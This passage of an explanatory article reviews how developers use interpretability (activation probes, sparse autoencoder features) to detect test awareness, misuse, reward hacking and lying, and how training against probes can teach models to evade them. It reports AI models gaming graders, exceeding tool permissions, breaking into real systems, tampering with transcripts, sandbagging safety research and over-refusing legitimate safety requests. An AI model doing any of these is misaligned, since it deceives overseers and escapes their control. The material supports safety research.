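Anthropic had argued that if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued some unintended goal, the assessment would probably have detected this. According to a post from Redwood Research, current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, neither behavioural tests nor inspection is the main reason to consider the release safe, and the real test of inspection will come when developers can no longer assume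 that their models are incapable of catastrophic harm.

Findings have changed smaller decisions, such as which training data to examine when Claude replied in Russian and which training transcripts to read closely. In these cases, a false lead wasted only some time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses activation probes in its internal monitoring, but it doesn't appear to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's figures for models' unstated awareness of being tested. It also doesn't appear to have said that reading a model's activations affected a release.

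Its best-known evidence about test awareness, from work with Apollo Research, comes from written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by FAR.AI, explains that when the researchers removed passages in which a model reasoned about being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased. This resembles the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, except that the researchers edited text instead of activations. Editing text is easier for outsiders to understand and repeat, but it works only if the model writes its suspicions down. The researchers also trained models not to scheme, and Longterm Wiki reports that this reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 but raised its test awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the apparent reduction in scheming may therefore have come from the extra awareness.

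Google DeepMind has a large interpretability team but doesn't appear to publish readings of a Gemini model's internals as evidence of alignment when it releases the model. Its study of Gemini's apparent self-preservation could have mattered to a release, but it didn't require such readings. The company's clearest use of them in a product is to counter misuse.

### Probes as safeguards in released models

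Monitoring systems constantly use readings of a model's internals to make decisions. A safeguard has to check whether each exchange would help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon. Having a second language model read every exchange takes a lot of compute, and a probe takes far less.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a system with two stages. A cheap first check screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only what the first one finds suspicious. The name refers to a written list of permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic generates training examples, and not to Claude's own constitution. Suppose that the strong classifier costs 40 units per exchange and the probe costs 0.2. If the probe passes on 2% of exchanges, the average cost is

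0.2 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.0,

which is a fortieth of the cost of running the strong classifier every time. The paper reports a saving of this size, a factor of 40 compared with its baseline classifier. It also combines probes with classifiers that read the text, which helps when the two make different mistakes.

The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's first version, in early 2025, had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Almost all users are harmless, so nearly every extra refusal blocks an ordinary question. Developers still sometimes accept more of these errors. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin and said they would continue to block some legitimate work.

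*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in the same month, describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that did well on short prompts did much worse on long ones. For example, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long document. If 200 harmful tokens score 3 each and the other 99,800 tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.992, and the probe doesn't fire. The researchers designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring parts of a text, and found that these probes also needed varied training examples. Pairing a probe with a language model that checked the uncertain cases gave the best accuracy for little computation. Google used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

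Probes can detect misuse without settling hard questions about a model's beliefs. People largely agree on whether a request is harmful, so researchers have reliable labels. The user is the one trying to evade the probe, and the model has no known reason to help by disguising its activations. Developers also see enough traffic to measure the probe's errors and adjust its threshold, and they can reverse a wrong refusal. They have none of these advantages when deciding whether to release a possibly deceptive model. The success of misuse probes is good evidence that probes can extract useful information from activations with little computation, but weak evidence that a probe could catch a model that was hiding its aims.

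### What company policies and the EU code ask for

Anthropic once expected interpretability to have a more formal role. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company wrote that safeguards for much more capable models might require methods of assurance that had not yet been worked out, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. The current policy commits the company to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the results, but doesn't specify how much of the evidence must come from the model's internals.

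Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the latest version for dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance that the risks are low. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Without such a commitment, even a reliable and troubling internal finding wouldn't automatically delay anything.

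The other companies' policies also rely mainly on capabilities and behaviour. OpenAI's, for example, ties its mandatory pause to a capability rating. In the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deceptive models. The company acknowledged that developers would need another safeguard once models could reason effectively in ways that people couldn't monitor, but it didn't require that safeguard to be inspection.

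Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, with state-of-the-art evaluations. They also agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate, and in many cases to involve independent evaluators. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets the code and a similar California law. The code doesn't require companies to base their safety cases on interpretability, and it doesn't specify what to do if a model passes every behavioural test but its activations suggest that it detected that it was being tested.

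## Tracing bad behaviour to its cause and retraining

Interpretability has helped developers more with explaining faults they had already noticed than with deciding whether to release a model. The developer starts with a transcript in which something went wrong and looks for what in training caused it. Researchers can often check a suspected cause against the training data, which they can't do for a suspected hidden goal.

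### From replies in Russian to faulty training examples

The most complete published case involves early Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoints that answered English prompts in other languages. In one prompt, a distressed person wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they were awake at 3 a.m. drinking vodka. The model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to have been the reason. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that an early version of the natural language autoencoder described the text as Russian at the word "next", before the vodka came up. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the same word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

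The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it. Other foreign languages hardly ever appeared, so the results weren't just due to a bias in the tool towards mentioning foreign languages. The model seemed to have a general tendency to guess a user's native language from slight cues.

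This habit led the researchers to suspect the mismatched training examples, in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not. A model trained on such pairs would predict the reply better if it could work out the prompt's original language. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

Finding them is good evidence, though a large training set contains examples to fit many wrong explanations too. Suppose the researchers gave their explanation a 30% chance of being right, and that they had a 90% chance of finding matching data if it was. If they would also have found something that seemed to match 20% of the time when they were wrong, the find raises the chance to

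(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%.

If a wrong explanation would have led to a match only 2% of the time, the chance that this explanation is right rises to 95%. Untranslated replies to translated prompts are an odd and specific fault, so 95% is probably closer to the truth.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what it did with the faulty pairs, or whether a model trained without them stopped switching languages. It says the behaviour occurred in earlier versions of Opus 4.6, so the company may have corrected the data, or later training may have suppressed the behaviour.

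### A suspected lie and a wrong answer key

Inspection can also suggest the wrong cause at first. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the rigged tool had returned 492, the first features researchers found concerned bugs and deception, so Anthropic's team considered whether the model had meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, instead suggested that the model had relied on its own calculation.

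When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote a message asking whether the model was sure about 491. This is further evidence that the model recognised its report as false. A developer who had accepted deception as the cause might have added general honesty training, when examples of accurately reporting surprising tool results might have been more useful.

Another fault came from incorrectly scored answers. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, and once wrote that a demon had possessed it. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with incorrect keys.

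Researchers already suspected that the model had memorised the wrong answers, and inspecting its internals supported this. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem, and a description of an activation from the same passage referred to 48 as the standard answer. Anyone can check the answer key by solving the problem, and the developer can then correct it. A feature for panic and anxiety would be a less useful guide to such errors, because it was active during answer thrashing but also in many long chains of thought that showed no distress.

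### Monitoring training transcripts

These investigations began with behaviour someone had noticed, but a training run produces far more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to search for problems in the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so at this scale. The automated pipeline mentioned earlier found a feature for each chosen concept by comparing texts with and without that concept. It then flagged any sampled transcript in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.

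A threshold of 1% still lets through a lot of material when there are many features. If the pipeline watched 50 features and each independently flagged 1% of transcripts, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of them. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but people would still have too much to read. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with uninteresting explanations, such as a model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

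In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task was scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model couldn't complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

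The pipeline also exposed a mistake in a training task. The task required deleting files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, and Anthropic worried that training on it might teach the model to ignore other restrictions that it represented as morally binding. In a case like this, the developer can supply the missing tool without changing the model. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected problems that the pipeline revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

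Monitoring had pointed to faulty tasks in the training of Opus 4.6 as well. In about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, features for awareness of being tested were active because the model really did suspect a test. The faulty tasks included one that involved a database nobody had set up and another that involved a false theorem. The model usually wrote down its suspicion in these cases, so searching the text might have found many of them too.

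The "No_macro_used=True" line also came from a training transcript, but natural language autoencoders revealed the unstated reasoning about a grader behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, when the descriptions would already total about 5 million tokens. Developers can use features, which take little compute, to choose transcripts and then generate descriptions only for the few that need explaining.

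Monitoring can reveal a problem without revealing its cause. Anthropic's researchers took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained model and the finished model continue them. Cheating on tasks and excessive eagerness had increased most during the later stages of training, while deception and destructive actions had fallen slightly.

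The researchers then tried to explain these changes from the model's internals, with little success. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activation didn't mean it had caused the change. In some cases they did better with a simple text search of the training data for phrases or commands from the misbehaviour, which found examples that had directly reinforced very similar actions. At least some of the faults may therefore have had no broader cause.

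### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is a good target for this kind of monitoring because it is common and developers can often fix the task that encourages it. In September 2026, Goodfire reported that three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked in 50–96% of attempts on three benchmarks. Goodfire counted reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory as hacking, so these percentages cover much more than stealing an answer key.

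Goodfire's researchers first looked for a direction in the model's activations associated with hacking. They recorded activations on simple, artificial code examples and subtracted the average for honest examples from the average for hacks. To see what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers designing machines for speed tests instead of normal use, and another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information in a picture. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure.

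According to Goodfire, the resulting probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by language models that read the chain of thought. A developer could use them to pause a run during a hack or to find broken and impossible tasks.

A probe's flags are less reliable when hacking is rare. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a different probe, whose threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts in its validation data. Suppose such a probe catches 80% of hacks. If half of 1,000 attempts are hacks, it flags 400 hacks and 25 honest attempts, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are hacks, it flags 8 hacks and about 50 honest attempts, so 14% of its flags are correct.

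Even a probe with this error rate could be good at finding faulty tasks. It would flag about 5 of 100 attempts at a sound task and about 42 of 100 at a task where the model hacks half the time, so the developer could tell the two tasks apart without relying on any single flag. This assumes false alarms are spread evenly across tasks, which may not be true. A probe fitted to other kinds of tasks might respond to something harmless in one task, such as code that discusses tests, and flag nearly every attempt.

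### Choosing the data before training

A developer can sometimes find a fault in the data before a model learns it. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly, was one source of ideas for this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after such training. They found features for misaligned "personas", and steering with the feature for a toxic persona affected the misbehaviour most. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

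The researchers had chosen the bad data themselves, so they already knew the original cause. The features helped explain why narrow examples had such broad effects. The retraining showed that a developer can reverse the behaviour with little effort, without removing the examples that produced it. A repair therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer has found the cause.

*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), applied a similar idea to screening training data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The researchers measured how strongly each training reply expressed the trait along this direction. They then subtracted the score of the model's own reply to the same prompt, because some prompts draw flattering replies from any model. If the training replies averaged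 2.1 and the model's own averaged 0.4, the difference of 1.7 would predict that training would make the model more sycophantic. The method could flag individual examples as well as whole datasets.

Screening for a chosen trait can miss problems that nobody thought of. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, let the data suggest what to look for. They studied preference data, which consists of pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Training on it with a reward r ideally produces a model that gives a reply y to a prompt x with probability

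π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability before training, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose that two replies are equally likely and equally helpful, but the preferred replies in the data happen to use more bold text, which adds 0.2 to the reward. If β is 0.1, the trained model favours the bold reply by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. A small accident in the data has become a strong habit.

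To find such accidents, Bhalla and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that tend to occur together and measured how much more active each group was in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. They then compared this difference u for one set of examples S with the rest of the dataset:

Δ = average of u within S − average of u outside S.

If features for refusing are 0.30 more active in the preferred replies to requests for medical advice, and 0.05 more active elsewhere, Δ is 0.25. A developer would expect training to make the model refuse medical questions in particular, and could then decide whether that was intended. Subtracting the average elsewhere also accounts for features that are more active in preferred replies only because those replies are longer.

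The team tested its predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used public dataset. Predictions based on groups of features accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, while those based on particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, accounted for 58%. However, the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would have missed any behaviour for which it had no feature.

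Separate tests of the model's behaviour are better evidence for the method. The analysis had found examples in Dolci of complying with unsafe requests, and after training on Dolci, the model scored lower on a test of refusing such requests. It also became more inclined to go along with speculative physics, another predicted change.

Even when the data responsible for a behaviour is found, deleting it may not reliably remove the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by rewriting a small part of the training data to encourage either mentions of goblins or broad traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. Removing the relevant words from the training examples was less reliable for the broad traits than for goblins, since cheerfulness can run through a whole reply. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting worked more consistently for the broad traits.

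### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests were a harder case, because nobody noticed them at the time. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It first found three incidents, involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a fourth, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6.

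Anthropic's researchers studied the replies in Russian while inspecting versions of that same model before its release in February. But even a good inspection tool can't explain a transcript that nobody has selected. The January break-in happened in a test built by an outside partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that Anthropic didn't find it until August.

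The experiment described earlier on Mythos 5's motives changed text rather than reading activations. It weakened the excuse that the model had simply believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of a narrow task, but these describe how the models behaved. To train these tendencies out reliably, the company would also need to know which tasks or rewards had produced them. One lead is the rise in excessive eagerness during Mythos Preview's later training.

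Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and evaluations. It then extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and asked outside testers to commit to precautions. These changes should make a similar incident easier to catch, even if the next model is just as inclined to cause one. Anthropic also agreed to an eight-week independent investigation by METR, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

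In its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. METR based this on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published readings of the agents' activations. Goodfire notes that models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Tampering would also be a problem for inspecting activations, because developers usually don't store every activation but can recompute them by running the same model on the same text. If an agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will be those for the altered text.

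### Safety research that models refused or did badly

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when the same kind of work was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

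Anthropic had investigated a more open version of the problem in Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models refused about 60% of a set of reasonable safety research requests, and Anthropic reduced this to 14% in Opus 4.6. In one of the remaining refusals, a user wanted to make test prompts more realistic so that models wouldn't recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 objected that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. The researchers wondered whether the model was using this objection to hide its real reason for refusing.

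Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the prompt, and the researchers found no additional signs of concealment when it gave its reasons. The model therefore seems to have mistaken the request for a harmful one, which fits the finding that users could often avoid a refusal by rewording the prompt. To reduce such mistakes, a developer could train on more examples of legitimate requests that look suspicious.

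A similar inspection of Astra might show whether its ethical doubts were present when it read a task or arose only after it had started to struggle. Since the gap grew during training, OpenAI could also compare checkpoints from before and after it grew and look at the training tasks in between. But even if the doubts came first, the same training that lowered Astra's effort could have caused them, and removing them might not raise its effort.

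### What it takes to confirm a cause

Steering can show that an internal representation affects behaviour. Anthropic's researchers cut off real Mythos Preview transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, and had the model continue under steering. Strengthening representations of "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. This is good evidence about what influences the model's decision to act at that moment, but it doesn't identify the training that made destructive actions likely.

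Researchers can misjudge what drove a model's behaviour in the moment if they try only one intervention. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Subtracting the feature made the search less likely, which suggests that the feature was driving it. But adding a moderate amount of it also made the search less likely, because the model more often stopped and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky act and a warning against it.

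To confirm that something in training caused a behaviour, a developer has to change it and retrain. Suppose a model switches language on 20 of 1,000 test prompts. Its developer could return to a checkpoint from before the suspect examples and train two new copies, one without those examples and one without the same number of randomly chosen examples. If the first copy switches on 1 prompt and the second on 19, the suspect examples probably caused most of the switching. If both switch on about 10, removing the suspect examples helped no more than removing random ones, and the improvement may come from some other difference in the new runs.

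Repeating a large training run for every fault would be too expensive. A cheaper test would be to take a checkpoint without the fault, add the suspect examples to its training, and see whether the fault appears. For the replies in Russian, Anthropic could train one copy of the checkpoint on the faulty pairs and another on the same pairs with the replies correctly translated into English. If only the first copy began answering English prompts in other languages, that would confirm the pairs as a cause, and the company would know to check for the same mistake whenever it translated training data.

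## What happens to detection when models are trained on internal signals

A developer who repairs a fault by changing the training data can check the result with the same probe as before. But if the probe's score was used in training, a clean result may only mean that the probe no longer detects the fault. Several groups have trained fairly small models on internal signals and then tested both the models' behaviour and the probes. Some models became more honest or less harmful, while others learned to evade the detector.

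### Honesty or evasion, depending on the detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what would happen if a company used a lie detector to help people label its training data. They built about 65,000 examples in which a chatbot knows some facts, such as that an app showed unsuitable content to children, and can answer a question about them truthfully or with a lie. Their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the examples. For the rest, they simulated labellers who preferred unnoticed lies to the truth, scoring a truthful answer 1, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2.

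If the detector catches a share t of the lies, the average reward for lying is

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t,

which is less than 1 whenever t is above a third. A model that couldn't predict which lies would pass should therefore stop lying even with a poor detector. But when Cundy and Gleave used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from answers it writes itself, detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. These models had apparently learned which kinds of lie would pass. In one run, a detector that caught 57% of lies led to a model that lied in 93% of its answers. With a detector that caught 95%, the model lied in only 8%, compared with about 22% for the original Llama.

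The outcome also depended on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the reference model's. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a very low β, the answers all began with the same odd phrase, "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", which evidently evaded the detector. The penalty helped because the reference model was fairly honest, and it would help much less if that model already lied.

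Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model has little opportunity to learn what the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave reran the original detector on the original Llama's activations instead of fitting a new detector to the trained models. Many of the most deceptive model's lies scored below the threshold but still well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

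Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes in reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking. Their *Obfuscation Atlas* found obfuscation in a realistic coding environment. The probes could lead to evasion instead of honesty, depending on the detector's quality, the training method and the regularisation.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

The hallucination experiment in *Features as Rewards* went better, though training accounts for only part of the 58% reduction in hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B for 360 steps, with rewards from probes that read a frozen copy of the original model. Of the reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions it wrote when a probe flagged a claim. The other 35 came from inserting these corrections and retractions into the answer as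 the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. When the researchers gave the original model the same flags and inserted its corrections, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't just become vaguer. The existing probes still worked on its activations. In one test, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all the false claims. The probes that supplied the reward were just as good at choosing between corrections when applied to the trained model as when applied to the frozen copy. The researchers didn't fit new probes. They concluded that learning to be accurate had been easier than evading the probes, but said that further training might change this.

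### Frozen and refitted probes

In an early test that fitted new probes after training, training on outputs surprisingly damaged detection more than training on a probe did. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma 3 1B write five replies to each of many toxic comments, and used a probe to choose the best and worst for DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose instead. New probes then reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the model trained with the probe, but only 0.77 on the one trained with the classifier. However, they ran each version only once, and with 100 test prompts the difference between 14% and 11% is three replies.

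Wehner and Fritz also added a probe's score to the loss while the model learned from toxic text. This barely limited the rise in toxicity, which reached 35% with the probe and 38% without it. New probes still worked well on both models.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) ran a much fuller comparison. They used probes as the only signal of good behaviour and let gradients flow through them, a method that most supporters of training on internals reject. For harmfulness, they trained Llama 3 8B, after removing its ability to refuse, and Mistral 7B, whose developers hadn't trained it to refuse. For honesty, they trained Qwen3 14B, which reasons before it answers.

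At each step the model wrote new answers, a probe scored every token, and training reduced

loss = probe loss + β × KL.

For a single linear probe, the probe loss is the average of max(0, 1 + s), where s is the probe's score on a token. The token that scored 0.54 in the earlier example would add 1.54, and a token adds nothing once its score is −1 or lower. The KL term uses separate, harmless conversations and compares the original model's probabilities for the next token, p₀, with the trained model's, p:

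KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p).

Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. With β at 16, the value used for Mistral, this adds about 3.6 to the loss. The penalty therefore pushes training strongly toward changes that preserve the model's behavior in harmless conversations.

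With the probe frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 scale, for every model and probe type. Training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless text in the same direction. For example, if the probe gives harmful text a score of 2 and harmless text a score of −2, lowering both by 3.5 gives −1.5 and −5.5. Neither new score triggers the probe or adds to the loss, but the two are still 4 points apart.

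A refitted probe would place its threshold between the new scores, so this kind of shift wouldn't help the model for long. Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every change to the model, recomputing activations for the same labelled answers. Harmfulness then fell much further, and they could choose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's ability on standard benchmarks. Fitting a completely new probe each time gave similar results.

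Refitting also raised Qwen's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. The score rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, and to 75% with several linear probes and a penalty whenever any of them fired. The model's general ability did not fall.

After training, new linear probes could still detect both harmfulness and dishonesty. Their AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is good evidence that training hadn't erased the concepts. But the main test used answers from existing datasets, so it shows only that the model still distinguished harmful from harmless text written by others. A harmful habit in the model's own answers could be harder to detect. On MASK itself, new probes reached only 0.73 even before training,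 and about 0.70 afterwards.

The ETH results support Nanda's expectations that refitting the probe would make training more effective and that a new probe would still work after training against a frozen one. They only weakly support his worry that refitting would leave models harder to probe, since detection got harder only in some later layers, and only when the researchers fitted the probe from scratch after every update. But the runs lasted just 50 updates on harmfulness and 30 on honesty, too few to rule out Nanda's warning that repeated refitting would "eventually" break probing.

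### Harmless answers that weren't refusals

The less harmful models rarely refused anything. In the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses redirected the request in a similar way, seemed to comply but included no usable instructions, or broke down into meaningless text, which was especially common with Mistral.

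The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't show the model what a good answer would be, and the training data included no refusals. Changing the subject was apparently an easy way to keep harmful content out of the activations. When another answer turned the bomb into a dessert recipe, a new probe still scored the word "bomb" highest, although it scored the whole answer as harmless.

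A developer might accept this result, since nobody learns how to make a bomb. But a clear refusal would serve a person with a legitimate question about a dangerous chemical better than a recipe would. An auditor might also mistake these answers for confusion.

Training with refitted probes did make the model harder to tamper with in one respect. Removing the internal direction for refusal raised the ordinary Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained with refitted probes, which had never relied much on refusing, it changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07.

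The honesty training didn't have this side effect. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen wrote one. The trained model stayed on the subject and replied that the animal had existed.

### Whether the probe acts through the loss or the reward

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) later repeated the harmfulness experiment and compared it with the company's preferred approach, rewarding or penalising text after the model has written it. They found that when gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether they froze or refitted it. New linear probes recovered 0.84 to 0.86. When the original probe supplied only a reward, it still scored 0.84 to 0.86.

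To check that the gradient was responsible, the team started with a method that scored text on a frozen copy of the model, then added a loss whose gradients passed through a fixed probe on the model being trained. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

These results qualify the ETH study's conclusion that training preserved monitoring. A developer could still fit a new monitor after training, but one who kept using the old monitor could be badly misled. After 400 training updates on Mistral, the old probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

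The rewards also reduced harmfulness more than the probe loss did. One reward used the difference between average activations for harmful and safe answers, read from a frozen copy of the model. It lowered harmfulness scores on one set of harmful prompts from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models, while the probe loss lowered them to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained on this reward refused 14–20% of safe requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with 2–10% for models trained on the probe loss. In longer runs, the reward-trained models' answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless. Fel and colleagues ran each setting once, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in training on internal signals.

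The researchers ran a second comparison three times, on a task where cheating was easy. Qwen3.5 9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, but the instructions gave only an interval containing that target. The model could find the exact target by opening a file that the instructions told it not to read, or by working out that the target was always the lowest number in the interval. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When the researchers subtracted an internal score for the forbidden action from the reward, the cheating nearly stopped and the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly.

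Again, the original probe's accuracy fell most when gradients passed through it, from 98% to 57%, compared with 87–90% for the other versions. New linear probes reached 97–98% in every case. The improvement in behavior carried over to chess puzzles that the models hadn't trained on. Models from ordinary training opened a forbidden file, which contained the best move, 99% of the time, while those trained with an internal score opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

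The honest shortcut scored as well as cheating, so the result is consistent with Nanda's argument that training on internals should work when the desired behavior is easy to learn. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if cheating were the only way to score well. An easy honest alternative also wasn't enough by itself, since the model learned to behave honestly in only one of three runs when the researchers simply discarded the attempts that cheated.

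### Where a removed concept can go

Fel and colleagues also studied the effect of removing a concept's direction from the activations. They trained an image model, DINOv2, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photos, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land, so the model could succeed using only the background.

The researchers then applied a method called LEACE to a middle layer to make the average activations for the two backgrounds equal. The original linear probe for the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44, and a newly trained one reached only 0.59, close to chance. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again, because the layers in between had converted the nonlinear information back into a linear form.

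A simple network shows why training puts a removed concept back. Suppose that an encoder turns the input into a list of activations, an operation P removes one direction from them, and a final layer with weights w makes the prediction. If the input contains an unwanted feature x, training changes the encoder's weights for x at the rate

−(Pw) × E(δx),

where δ is the error on each example and E is the average. Nothing changes along the removed direction, because P has deleted that part of w. But if x would still help to reduce the error, E(δx) isn't zero, and the encoder starts to write x along the other directions that the final layer reads.

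Suppose the activations have two numbers, P removes the first, and the final layer gives the second a weight of 0.5. If the best prediction includes 0.4x, then E(δx) is −0.4 just after the removal, and the encoder begins adding x to the second number at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

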